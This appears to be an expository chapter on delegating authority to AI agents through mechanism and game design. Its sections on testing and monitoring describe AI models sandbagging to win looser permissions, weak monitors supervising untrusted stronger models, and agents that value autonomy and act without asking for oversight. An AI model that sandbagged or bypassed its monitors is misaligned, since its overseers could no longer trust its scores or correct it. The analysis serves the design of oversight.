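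Suppose the principal keeps formal authority and also investigates, succeeding half the time. When it succeeds, it chooses its own favourite, and otherwise it accepts the agent's proposal. The agent's work can therefore affect the decision only half the time, so the agent maximises e/2 − e²/2 by choosing e = 1/2, and the principal gets 1/2 + α/4 on average. If the agent has formal authority, it maximises e − e²/2 by choosing e = 1, and the principal gets α. Ignoring the effort the principal spends investigating, it should hand over the decision if α is above 2/3.

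A principal who keeps formal authority but is too busy to investigate also gets α, because the agent knows the principal will accept its proposals. With α = 0.8, the busy principal gets 0.8, while the diligent one gets 0.7. Overload is one of six factors that Aghion and Tirole list as increasing subordinates' real authority, along with lenient rules, urgent decisions, reputation, performance measurement and having several superiors.

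Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) object in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and a boss can delegate only informally. In the example, a principal that hands over the decision and then finds its own favourite option would like to take the decision back. An agent that expects this will work less hard. Developers who can revoke an AI agent's permissions at any time face the same problem if they want the agent to rely on having them.

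### How much freedom should an informed agent have?

A standard example quantifies the trade-off between information and bias. The principal wants the action a to match a state θ, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The principal's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent knows θ but prefers the action θ + 0.2.

| Who decides | Action taken | Principal's expected loss |
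|---|---|---|
| The principal, knowing nothing | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| The principal, after hearing the agent's unverified claim | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.061 |
| The agent, without limits | θ + 0.2 | 0.040 |
| The agent, with a limit of 0.8 | θ + 0.2, but at most 0.8 | 0.029 |

An uninformed principal does best by choosing the middle, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With full delegation, the action is always 0.2 too high, so the loss is 0.2² = 0.04.

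Asking for advice helps less than delegating, because the principal will correct for the agent's bias and the agent will exaggerate in response. In the best equilibrium, the agent says only whether θ is above or below 0.1, and the principal chooses 0.55 or 0.05 accordingly. At θ = 0.1 the agent prefers 0.3, which is equally far from both choices, so it has no reason to lie on either side of that point. Any more detailed report would give it a reason to lie.

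The limit of 0.8 affects the agent's choice only when θ is above 0.6. In those states the agent chooses 0.8, which is their average and therefore the best single action for a principal who knows only that θ is above 0.6. In the other states, the agent still uses its information. For a bias b below 0.5, the same reasoning gives a best limit of 1 − b and a loss of b² − 4b³/3. The principal does better with full delegation than by deciding alone only if b is below about 0.29, but delegation with the best limit is better than deciding alone for any b below 0.5.

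A principal could also keep the decision and promise to choose, for each report, the action the agent would choose within the limit. However, it would be tempted to break the promise, because it would have to choose an action it knew was 0.2 too high. Delegating authority is therefore a substitute for commitment, provided the principal can't take the authority back after seeing what the agent does.

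Bergemann and colleagues extend the example to a principal that doesn't know the agent's bias. As long as no possible bias exceeds the limit, the best limit is 1 − √E[b²], and letting the agent choose from a menu of limits gains nothing. The principal would like to give more biased agents tighter limits, but those agents want looser limits the most.

Uncertainty about the bias can even help when the bias is large on average. Under the best limit, the formulas give an expected loss of 0.075 for an agent with a bias of exactly 0.4, and 0.073 for an agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. The limit restrains the agent if its bias is high, and the agent makes better use of its freedom if its bias is low.

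### When test scores determine permissions

AI developers test models before release and use the results to decide how to deploy them. Bergemann and colleagues treat this deployment policy as a public commitment that sets a model's permissions based on its test scores. A model that understands the policy may sandbag (underperform on purpose) if a lower score would get it more freedom.

In the sandbagging application, capability c is the highest action a model can take, and bias depends only on capability. The developer knows how bias varies with capability but doesn't know how capable a given model is. The developer limits the model's actions according to its test score. As before, a model can hide capability but not fake it.

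If the developer knew c, it would set the limit at 1 − b(c), or at c if the model couldn't reach that limit. The next table applies this rule to two of the paper's example relationships between capability and bias.

| Capability | Bias, if more capable models are less biased | Ideal limit | Bias, if more capable models are more biased | Ideal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
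| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

When more capable models are less biased, the ideal limit rises with capability. Sandbagging would only get a model a lower limit, so every model does its best on the test. The developer then does as well as if it could see capability and bias directly. The most biased models can't benefit from their bias because they can't fake the capability that would get them a higher limit.

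When more capable models are more biased, the ideal limit eventually falls as capability rises. A model with a capability of 1.0 would get a limit of 0.70 if it performed fully on the test, but 0.78 if it performed like a model with a capability of 0.8. To remove this incentive to underperform, the limit must never fall as the score rises. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the developer's best option is then to set the same limit for every model, which makes the test useless. If capabilities between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, their formula gives a common limit of about 0.75, which is too strict for some models and too loose for the most capable ones.

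In a third case, moderately capable models are the most biased. The developer should then set the same limit for a range of these models and relax it for models shown to be capable enough to trust.

The formal model assumes that the developer knows which case applies, which is an empirical question. It also assumes that capability determines bias exactly, but two equally capable AI models could well have different biases. A policy that imposes tighter restrictions on higher scores gives AI models a reason to sandbag whenever they prefer looser ones. There is often a good safety reason for such a policy, since a more capable model can do more damage. The developer would therefore need tests that are hard to fail on purpose, or some other evidence of capability.

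### How much authority should a weak monitor have?

Developers also use trusted, weaker AI models to supervise stronger, untrusted ones. The monitor needs some authority over the stronger model, but it may be biased too. Bergemann and colleagues compare three ways to give it authority, using the same quadratic losses.

The stronger model, or actor, knows θ and has bias b. The monitor doesn't know θ but can see b, for example by reading the actor's written reasoning. The monitor's own bias is w, so it would like the action to be θ + w. It can have one of three powers:

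- **Permissions:** The monitor either lets the actor do as it likes or blocks it, in which case the action is 0.5.
- **Delegation:** The monitor chooses which actions the actor may take.
- **Rewards:** The monitor chooses how much reward the actor gets for each action.

Each power includes the one before it, so the monitor always prefers the last. With rewards, it can replace the actor's bias with its own, w, so the actor chooses θ + w in every state. The human then loses w², whatever the actor's bias was.

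Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the actor either is unbiased or has a bias of 0.3. A monitor with only permissions approves both, so the human loses nothing from the unbiased actor and 0.09 from the biased one. With delegation, it limits the biased actor to 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.063. But it also forbids the unbiased actor to go below 0.2, because it wants higher actions than the human does, and this costs the human 0.003. With rewards, the loss is 0.01 for either actor. The human's expected loss depends on how likely the actor is to be biased:

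| Chance that the actor is biased | Permissions | Delegation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

The human should give the monitor more power when the actor is more likely to be biased, and less when the monitor is more biased. If the chance of a biased actor is 5 per cent, the best choice is rewards when the monitor's bias is 0.05, delegation when it is 0.07, and permissions when it is 0.1.

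The human can do better still by choosing which reward schedules the monitor may pick from. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu with one schedule for each possible bias of the actor, so the monitor reports the actor's bias by picking a schedule. If the report is right, the schedule cancels the bias and the actor chooses θ. Each schedule also rewards two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, just enough that the actor takes one of them in some states if the report is wrong. The monitor would lose more from these extreme actions than it could gain by misreporting to shift the ordinary ones, so it reports honestly. The human needs to know only an upper bound on the monitor's bias.

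In theory, this menu gives the human the best possible result, but that depends on the monitor estimating the actor's bias correctly. If an honest monitor underestimates the bias by 0.05 and the upper extreme action is 1.8, the actor takes that action 5 per cent of the time. The human's expected loss is then about 0.036, more than three times the loss when a monitor with a bias of 0.1 has free choice of rewards. A designer who expects mistakes might therefore prefer one of the three simpler powers. In a real system, an extreme action might also do irreversible damage.

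### What if the agent decides when to ask?

The monitor can intervene whether or not the actor agrees. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a person can correct an AI agent only if the agent asks. At each step, the agent chooses whether to play (act on its own) or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
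| Agent plays | The agent's proposed action goes ahead | The agent's proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The agent's proposed action goes ahead | The person can approve it, replace it or shut the agent down |

The person has no authority while the agent plays, even if they are watching. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to isolate the agent's reasons for deferring. Unlike the earlier off-switch models, their model covers many steps and penalizes asking and overseeing.

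The main theorem says that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in one state, the person doesn't lose. The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, in which a single shared function Φ captures what each side gains by changing its own policy. If π_A and π_H are the policies of the agent and the person, their values can then be written as

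V_A = Φ(π_A, π_H) + U_A(π_H)

V_H = Φ(π_A, π_H) + U_H(π_A)

When the agent changes its policy, U_A stays the same, so the agent gains only if Φ rises. The person then benefits from the rise in Φ, but U_H may also change. The second assumption, ask-burden, is that U_H doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Under both assumptions, the person doesn't lose.

Much depends on the second assumption. Suppose that in a single round, playing lowers both sides' payoffs by 1 because the person can't correct a mistake, but the agent also gets a private benefit of 2 from acting on its own. If the agent plays, it gains 1 overall and the person loses 1. This is still a potential game, with the private benefit included in Φ, but U_H falls by 2 when the agent plays. The ask-burden assumption therefore excludes an agent that values autonomy for its own sake, one of the agents a designer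 would worry about most.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the theorem is then trivial, because anything that raises one side's value raises the other's equally. They treat the assumptions as requirements for designers to meet. They also describe a strict shutdown rule that meets them without identical rewards.

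They prove a weaker result for rewards that are only similar. If each side's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, the person's loss from such a switch is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the current one. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 400κ, so small differences could add up to a large loss in a long task.

The experiments use a shared reward with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In the first, Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross a grid and then put lava on its usual route. They left the agent's navigation unchanged and trained only its choice to play or ask and the person's choice to trust or oversee. When the person stepped in, the program chose a safe action at random. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero. By the end, the agent asked in about 28 per cent of steps, and the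 person oversaw at about the same rate.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or payment services. Language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the person. Across ten training runs, the agent learned to ask in 99.4 per cent of risky states and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The simulated person oversaw 99.8 per cent of risky states and 2.7 per cent of safe ones.

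Two learners with the same reward can therefore learn when to use a review step that reduces their reward. The experiment doesn't test what happens if a real person gets tired, misjudges a risk or fails to respond, or whether an agent with goals of its own would keep asking. For such an agent, a designer would need to let the person intervene without being asked, or find a way to make acting without asking unattractive in risky states.

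### Seven historical institutions as agent workflows

With more than two agents, the designer also has to divide authority among those who propose, review and carry out the work. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) turned seven historical institutions into workflows for language-model agents and compared them with a single agent. They tested each form with three models on two benchmarks, PinchBench, which has 23 short tool-use tasks, and ClaweBench, which has 104 longer tasks. The table gives the average PinchBench scores in per cent.

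| Form | How it divides authority | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Chain of specialists, with an observer | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet Union | Chain of specialists | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Longer chain of specialists | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | One reviewer can send plans back; six ministries carry them out | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
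| United States | Five review stages, any of which can end the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Four units work independently, with an observer | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven voters decide by majority | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

No form is best for all three models. The Tang workflow is the best for MiniMax and the worst for Gemini. The Edo workflow is the best for Gemini but scores only 12.3 with Kimi. The best form also changes with the benchmark, and the differences are much smaller on ClaweBench:

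| Benchmark | Model | Best form | Worst form | Gap in points | Gap without the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | MiniMax | Tang | Single agent | 57 | 45 |
| PinchBench | Kimi | Mongol | Soviet | 59 | 59 |
| PinchBench | Gemini | Edo | Tang | 61 | 61 |
| ClaweBench | MiniMax | Qin-Han | United States | 12 | 12 |
| ClaweBench | Kimi | Soviet | Single agent | 8 | 8 |
| ClaweBench | Gemini | Qin-Han | United States | 10 | 10 |

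The single agent is the worst form for MiniMax on PinchBench and Kimi on ClaweBench, so those gaps partly measure the effect of having several agents rather than one. Excluding the single agent reduces the MiniMax gap from 57 to 45 points and barely changes the Kimi gap.

The clearest failure occurred in the Tang workflow, where a reviewer can send a plan back to the planner any number of times. Tasks took an average of 5.9 steps with MiniMax, but with Kimi the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks hit the 32-step limit without approval. The framework includes an optional rule that forces approval after a set number of rejections, which would limit the reviewer's authority.

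In the American workflow, a rejection ends the task, which prevents endless revision but makes every mistaken rejection final. If each of five reviewers independently rejects one good plan in ten by mistake, 41 per cent of good plans fail. If a single reviewer with the same error rate sent plans back instead, a good plan would need only about 1.1 submissions on average. Returning plans therefore adds little work when the planner can satisfy the reviewer, but a great deal when it can't. Final vetoes limit the amount of work at the expense of losing some good plans.

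Fei and colleagues suggest that the share of stages devoted to review predicts the risk of such loops, but their data provide little support for this. Only two of the forms give reviewers a veto, and the loop occurred in the one with the lower share of review stages (0.17 compared with 0.56). Looping doesn't explain the Tang workflow's poor result with Gemini, since those tasks took only 5.6 steps on average.

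Each result comes from a single run of one model under one form on one benchmark, with no error bars reported. On PinchBench, one task is worth more than four points, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the largest gaps, but a technical problem could have caused some of them. Kimi scored zero on at least 16 of the 23 tasks under every form except the Mongol one, yet had the highest average of the three models on the harder benchmark. Something other than the division of authority may therefore have gone wrong on PinchBench.

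Fei and colleagues describe the form as the only thing they varied, but the agents and their instructions changed with it. The workflows had between one and ten agents, each with its own instructions and historical persona. The Athenian voters, for example, had different political leanings. A fairer test of authority would keep the agents and their instructions the same and change only who can reject a plan and what happens after a rejection.

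The agents also had no conflicting interests. All were supposed to complete the same task, and none stood to gain by blocking a good plan or approving a bad one. The results are therefore about coordination and error correction, not about whether dividing powers restrains an agent with a different goal. Fei and colleagues chose the seven forms by hand from history, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a program searching over workflows would find a better one.

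## How can a program search over game forms?

Fei and colleagues picked their seven workflows by hand. A program could instead list every game form the designer could set up, predict play under each, and keep the one with the highest value. This is quick for the five forms of the worker and the checker, but it soon becomes impractical because the number of forms grows much faster than the number of decisions.

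### Counting the forms

Suppose one player has ten decision points that all offer the same actions. A designer who chooses what this player can see has to group the ten points into information sets. There are 115,975 ways to do that, from ten separate sets (the player always knows where it is) to one set (the player can't tell any of the points apart). If the designer also chooses which of two players controls each set, the number rises to 4,412,798. At one second per form, a program would need 32 hours to check every form in the first case and 51 days in the second. With twenty points and one player, there are about 52 trillion groupings, which would take 1.6 million years to check.

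Perfect recall, the assumption that players remember everything they knew and did earlier, rules out some groupings. Suppose five of the ten points come after the player chose to inspect and the other five after it chose to trust. The player remembers its choice, so no information set can mix the two halves. Each half then has 52 groupings, which gives 52 × 52 = 2,704 in total. If all ten points follow one another on a single path, perfect recall allows only one grouping. But if the points differ only in what other players have done, it doesn't rule out any groupings.

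### How a new road can slow everyone down

A program that can't check every form might start with one and keep making small improvements. But a change that looks helpful can make every player worse off. Roughgarden (2007) explains an example of this, found by Braess in 1968, in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*.

A very large number of drivers travel from s to t, going through either v or w. The roads from s to v and from w to t are narrow, and each takes x hours if a share x of the drivers uses it. The roads from v to t and from s to w are wide and always take one hour. Half the drivers take each route, so everyone's trip takes ½ + 1 = 1.5 hours.

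Suppose we now add a road from v to w that takes no time. Reaching w through v takes at most an hour, so it is never slower than the direct road. Likewise, a driver at v never loses time by going on through w. All the drivers therefore use both narrow roads, and the trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 hours. A driver who switches back to an old route alone still takes 2 hours. Giving drivers this extra option made everyone's trip half an hour longer.

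The designer can fix this by closing the new road, but in a large network the harmful roads are hard to find. A network with 30 optional roads has more than a billion possible versions. Roughgarden gives results for two cases:

- If travel times rise linearly with traffic, as in the example, closing roads can never reduce travel time by more than a factor of 4/3. Doing nothing is therefore always within a factor of 4/3 of the best choice. Unless P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for a huge class of problems thought to be hard, no fast algorithm can guarantee anything better than doing nothing.
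- If travel times can rise in any way, the possible damage grows with the network. With 20 junctions, closing nine roads can make trips ten times faster. Closing a single road can at most halve the travel time, so a program that tests one closure at a time may see only a small part of the possible gain.

These are worst cases, and a search may do much better in an ordinary network. But they show that a program can't assume that more options help, or that it can tell which ones do harm.

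### Writing a form so that a program can change it

The way a program stores a game form determines which changes are easy to make. A game tree shows the whole game, and standard software can solve it. The program can let the checker see the worker's effort by splitting one information set in two. Changing who moves first is harder because the program has to rebuild the tree.

Writing a tree by hand also takes a lot of work. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, had language models turn written rules into trees for Gambit, a program that computes equilibria. The models often got hidden information wrong when they wrote the whole tree at once, so the researchers had them identify the information sets first, then write the full tree and correct any errors that Gambit reported. The best model handled all 18 of the researchers' own test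 games, which included simple poker. Someone still has to compare each tree with the rules, because Gambit can't detect a valid tree that represents the wrong game.

An influence diagram is more compact. It has a node for each decision, chance event and payoff, and an arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows. In Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, diagrams of this general kind distinguish an attacker who decides independently of a defender from one whose decision depends on what the defender did. The simultaneous and worker-first forms differ by one arrow, from effort to inspection. An arrow reveals the whole decision, so a designer who wants to reveal only part of it has to add a node for a signal. The search is still large, because ten decisions in a fixed order have 45 possible arrows between them, which makes about 35 trillion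 diagrams.

The product form drops the tree altogether. Heymann and Lanctot (2025), in *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding*, use it because they need to change what players know without rebuilding the game. It starts with a list of every combination of chance events and actions. For the worker and the checker, this gives four combinations:

{careful, sloppy} × {inspect, trust}

Each player then has an information map, which assigns the same label to combinations the player can't tell apart when it chooses. The four combinations are the same in every form, but the labels change. The checker's map gives "careful" and "sloppy" the same label in the simultaneous form and different labels in the worker-first form. In the checker-first form, the worker's map gives "inspect" and "trust" different labels.

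This freedom lets a program write down impossible games. Suppose each player could see the other's choice before making its own. The worker might plan to take care only if the checker inspects, while the checker plans to inspect only if the work is sloppy. No pair of choices fits both plans, so the program has to reject any set of maps that permits such a loop. It can also test for perfect recall, which requires that if two histories looked different to a player at one turn, or the player acted differently in them, they still look different at its later turns.

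Ostrom's types of rule offer a notation closer to how people describe institutions. Montes and colleagues store a description in three files, one each for the agents, the physical setting and the rules. Each rule has an "if, then, where" form and a priority, and overrides conflicting rules with lower priority. Their software works out who takes part, which roles they have and what they can do, and then builds the game tree step by step.

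In their example, two fishers compete for two fishing spots. Under the default rules, they fight whenever they both go to the same spot and then both stay or both leave. The model predicts violence about half the time. A rule that the first to arrive keeps the spot ends the fights, but the fishers still race for the better spot. A rule that lets a randomly chosen fisher announce a spot in advance ends both the fights and the race.

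People wrote these rules, and the software only predicted their effects. A program could instead generate sets of rules by switching optional ones on and off, although 20 optional rules make 1,048,576 combinations. The language has no information rules yet, so a search using it could change who may act and what follows from their actions, but could not directly change what they see.

### Which differences can the program ignore?

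Some trees look different but describe the same situation. In the simultaneous form, the program can draw either the worker or the checker at the top, because neither sees the other's choice. The program can also draw one decision as several steps. A worker could choose among "careful", "sloppy" and "very sloppy" at once, or first decide whether to be careful and, if not, how sloppy to be. Both versions lead to the same results if nobody else moves and the worker learns nothing between the steps. There are 26 ways to arrange a choice among four options into one or more steps, and the program needs to examine only one of them.

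According to *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019), two trees have the same map from plans to paths, apart from labels, exactly when a program can turn one into the other using only these two changes, reordering simultaneous moves and merging or splitting a player's consecutive moves. The result covers finite trees with perfect recall and no chance moves.

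An older result by Thompson uses four changes and treats more trees as equivalent. It compares only the payoffs for each combination of strategies, so it can treat a sequential game and a simultaneous one as equivalent. This equivalence is too coarse for a designer who relies on subgame perfection, which depends on the order of moves. One of Thompson's changes can also turn a game with perfect recall into one without it.

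Even the stricter test assumes ideal players. Battigalli and colleagues note that only a player who moves first can worry about being spied on, even though the order makes no difference if spying is impossible. Cobben and colleagues found that language models can also react to the order of options in a prompt. A program that predicts play by running such models should therefore test a few equivalent versions of a game before treating them as the same.

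### A linear program for outcome rules

The revelation principle removes the tree from the search whenever its assumptions hold. What remains is a table that assigns an outcome to each combination of reports, and automated mechanism design fills in that table. Let t be a combination of types, o an outcome, v(o, t) the designer's value, and x(o | t) the probability that the mechanism picks o when the agents report t. The program solves

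maximise Σₜ Pr(t) Σₒ x(o | t) v(o, t)

subject to the incentive constraint

Σ Pr(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) Σₒ [x(o | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) − x(o | t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ)] uᵢ(o, tᵢ) ≥ 0

for every agent i, true type tᵢ and false report t′ᵢ. The outer sum runs over the other agents' types. The constraint means that an agent can't expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1 for each t. If honesty has to be best whatever the others report, the program imposes the inequality separately for each t₋ᵢ. If agents are free to walk away, it adds a constraint that taking part must be at least as good for them.

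Suppose an AI agent asks for access to a tool. It is equally likely to need the tool or merely find it convenient, and only the agent knows which. The designer can grant full access, offer a restricted version or refuse.

| | Full access | Restricted version | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff if it needs the tool | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent's payoff if it doesn't | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Designer's payoff if the agent needs the tool | 5 | 0 | 0 |
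| Designer's payoff if it doesn't | −5 | 1 | 0 |

Both types rank the three outcomes in the same order. If a deterministic rule gave them different outcomes, the type with the worse outcome would lie, so the designer has to treat both alike. Its best option is to offer everyone the restricted version, which is worth 0.5 on average.

If the rule can be random, the designer can offer a choice between the restricted version for certain and full access with probability p. An agent that doesn't need the tool is honest if 3 ≥ 4p, so p can be as high as 3/4. At p = 3/4, an agent that needs the tool prefers the gamble, which is worth 7.5 to it, to the restricted version, which is worth 2. The designer's average payoff rises to ½ · (¾ · 5) + ½ · 1 = 2.375. The linear program finds this rule, which refuses a quarter of the requests for full access at random.

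Letting the rule use chance also makes the best rule easier to find. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that, in settings without payments, finding the best rule is NP-complete if the rule can't use chance but tractable if it can. The designer loses nothing by allowing chance and sometimes gains, as in the example. *Automated Mechanism Design* shows that most versions of the problem without chance are hard even when only one agent reports a type.

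"Tractable" here is relative to the size of the table. With five agents, ten possible types each and three outcomes, the program has to choose 300,000 probabilities. With ten agents, it has to choose 30 billion. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, add that the answer may be a huge table that gives people little insight. Designers can shrink the problem by searching only a family of rules with a few adjustable parameters, but a person has to think of a good family.

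Because the program works on one setting at a time, it can sometimes get around impossibility theorems such as Gibbard's, which concern rules that must work for every possible set of preferences. The designer has to solve the problem again if the setting changes.

### Optimal mechanisms inside a game tree

If the agents act several times, the designer can keep the game tree fixed and add a mediator that receives their reports and sends them private recommendations during play. The program then searches for the mediator's best plan. As before, it assumes that agents report honestly and follow the recommendations, and it adds constraints so that no agent gains by lying or disobeying. These constraints must now also cover deviations that span several stages.

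The program can choose a probability for each path instead of listing every plan, which would take too long. A mediator with ten separate yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 complete plans but needs only 20 probabilities. If the mediator remembers everything it hears (perfect recall), these probabilities and the agents' constraints form a linear program whose size grows moderately with the tree. Without perfect recall, this method fails. Heymann and Lanctot point out that several standard methods for solving games fail for the same reason, for example when a team counts as one player but its members can't share what they see.

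Linear programs can also find the best commitment in a two-player game. The designer solves one for each action the follower could take and keeps the best result. For the checker's public inspection rate, the program for a careful worker gives the familiar rate of one in three, worth 3.67, while the program for a sloppy worker gives 0.33. Like the mediator's plan, this commitment is the best for a given tree, so a designer comparing move orders has to repeat the calculation for each one.

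### Synthesis from a logical specification

Instead of giving the program a value to maximise, a designer can write down conditions that the form must meet. The program then looks for a form that satisfies them or shows that no form in the class does. For the worker and the checker, the conditions might be:

1. In every equilibrium, the work is always careful.
2. In every equilibrium, the checker inspects at most half the time.

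The form in which the worker decides everything and the simultaneous form both fail the first condition. The checker-first form fails the second because the checker always inspects. The public rate and the worker-first form meet both conditions.

An advantage of this method is that the conditions can cover every equilibrium, whereas the linear program only ensures that honesty is one of them. But many logical languages consider only strategies without randomising. The simultaneous form has no equilibrium in such strategies, so any statement about "every equilibrium" is trivially true, and the program would accept a form in which half the work is sloppy. The designer therefore has to add a third condition, that an equilibrium exists.

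Checking every strategy is also slow. A player with two actions at each of ten information sets has 1,024 definite strategies, so two such players have more than a million combinations. The program has to test each combination for profitable deviations and repeat this for every candidate form. The method therefore suits small games in which a single mistake would have serious consequences.

### Neural networks that design auctions

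A neural network can replace the table of outcomes when bids can take any value. The network takes the bids as input, and its output determines who wins and what each bidder pays. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise revenue on simulated bidders who report honestly. Bidders might gain by lying, so the program also estimates the most each one could gain, called regret, and subtracts a penalty for it from the revenue.

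The size of the penalty matters. Take two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both report honestly and the winner pays its own bid, the seller earns 2/3 on average. A second-price auction earns only 1/3. But in the pay-your-bid auction, a bidder who knew the rival's bid could win by bidding just above it, and this makes the total regret of the two bidders 1/3 on average. In the second-price auction, the regret is 0. If λ is the penalty per unit of regret, the program compares

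2/3 − λ/3 with 1/3

and picks the pay-your-bid auction whenever λ is below 1. It would then count on revenue that disappears once the bidders stop being honest.

Training usually reduces regret but does not eliminate it, and the program measures regret only for the values and lies it samples. Liu and colleagues name expressiveness, strategy-proofness and handling several bidders as the main challenges for this approach. The finished rule is also hard to interpret because it is a large set of weights.

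### Reinforcement learning of rules

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that bring a high reward. A search over rules can use one learner to set a rule, such as a tax or an inspection rate, and other learners to play under it. The first learner's reward is the designer's value. This works even when nobody can derive the equilibrium, because the program observes how the learners play.

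The two levels have to learn at suitable speeds, so that the worker adjusts to a new inspection rate before the checker's learner evaluates it. Suppose the rate starts at 50 per cent and the worker has learned to be careful, which gives the checker a payoff of 3.5. If the checker's learner lowers the rate to 10 per cent, the payoff rises to 3.9 before the worker adjusts, and the learner shifts towards fewer inspections. The worker then learns to be sloppy, and the payoff falls to 0.1.

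The program can reduce this problem by letting the players adapt fully after each change in the rule, although this takes longer. Even then, the checker's payoff drops sharply at the best rate, from almost 3.67 just above one in three to 0.33 just below it. A learner that keeps experimenting near that rate will sometimes get the lower payoff. The method has no general guarantee, and its result applies only to agents like those in the training.

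### Language models that write mechanism code

A language model can write the outcome rule as a short piece of code, which people can read and test. Liu and colleagues apply this idea to auctions, among other problems. Their program goes through four steps:

1. A person supplies a template with a blank function that decides who wins.
2. A language model fills in the function, using earlier functions that did well as examples.
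3. A fixed routine repairs the function so that honest bidding is always best, and works out the payments.
4. A simulation estimates the revenue, and the program keeps good functions for the next round.

The repair uses a result by the economist Roger Myerson. Bidders can safely bid what an item is worth to them if a winner would still win with a higher bid and pays the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose the model's code sells an item to a bidder who bids between 40 and 50 or above 70. Someone who values it at 60 would lose by bidding honestly but could win by bidding 45. The repair raises the price to 70, so only bids above 70 win. If the bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the chance of a sale under honest bidding falls from 40 to 30 per cent. Because the simulation scores the repaired code, functions whose repair lowers their score a lot tend to drop out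 of the search.

*Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Thach, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty instead. The problem is to place facilities along a line based on where people say they want them. Suppose three people want a single facility at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. A rule that picks the average puts it at 0.5, but the third person can move it to about 0.53 by reporting 1. A rule that picks the middle report puts it at 0.4, and nobody can bring it closer to their preferred location by lying.

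The program keeps a population of rules, each with a description in plain English, Python code and a score. The score is the average distance to the nearest facility, plus 1 if the estimated regret exceeds a small threshold. On a line of length 1, the average distance can't exceed 1, so the penalty ranks nearly every manipulable rule below the rules that can't be manipulated. When the best rules stop improving, the language model also rewrites its own instructions for creating new rules.

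Thach and colleagues acknowledge that this means honesty is only approximately the best strategy, because the program tests a limited number of preferences and lies. The repair in Liu and colleagues' auctions gives an exact guarantee, but someone has to find a suitable repair for each type of problem. Both programs search over outcome rules in which people report once, so they don't change who moves when or what each party sees.

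### Automatic search over agent workflows

A workflow for AI agents is code that determines which agents take part, what each one receives, who reviews whose work and when the task ends. A program can change this governance structure directly by editing the code. Typically, a language model proposes an edit, such as adding a second reviewer or hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewer, and the program runs the new workflow on a set of tasks. It then keeps the workflow, discards it or uses it as the basis for further edits.

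Running the agents requires no theory of how they behave, but it is expensive and noisy. Testing all 115,975 groupings of ten decision points on 100 tasks each would take 11.6 million runs. If a workflow truly succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its score on 100 tasks will often be off by about 5 percentage points. If a program tests 20 workflows that all truly succeed 60 per cent of the time, the best of them will score about 69 per cent on average, by luck alone. The program therefore needs to test the winner on fresh tasks to find out how good it is.

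The tasks also determine what the search can find. If all the agents try to complete the task, as in Fei and colleagues' experiments, nothing in the search favors keeping a safeguard against an agent with other goals. The program may even remove the safeguard, because reviews take time and sometimes reject good work.

| Method | What the program varies | How it predicts play | What it guarantees |
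|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | The outcome for each combination of reports | Constraints make honesty an equilibrium | The best rule for the stated types and probabilities; bad equilibria may remain |
| Mediator in a game tree | Messages and recommendations at each stage | Constraints make honesty and obedience an equilibrium | The best plan for that tree; bad equilibria may remain |
| Logical synthesis | Any part of a small, finite form | It checks all equilibria of a given kind | The form meets the conditions, or no form in the class does |
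| Neural auction design | The weights that turn bids into winners and payments | It assumes honesty and estimates the gain from lying | Usually only that lying brings little gain in the sampled cases |
| Reinforcement learning | Adjustable rules, such as taxes or inspection rates | Simulated agents learn under each rule | Nothing in general |
| Code from language models | The outcome rule, as readable code | It assumes honesty, after a repair or with a penalty | Exact honesty with a valid repair, approximate honesty with a penalty |
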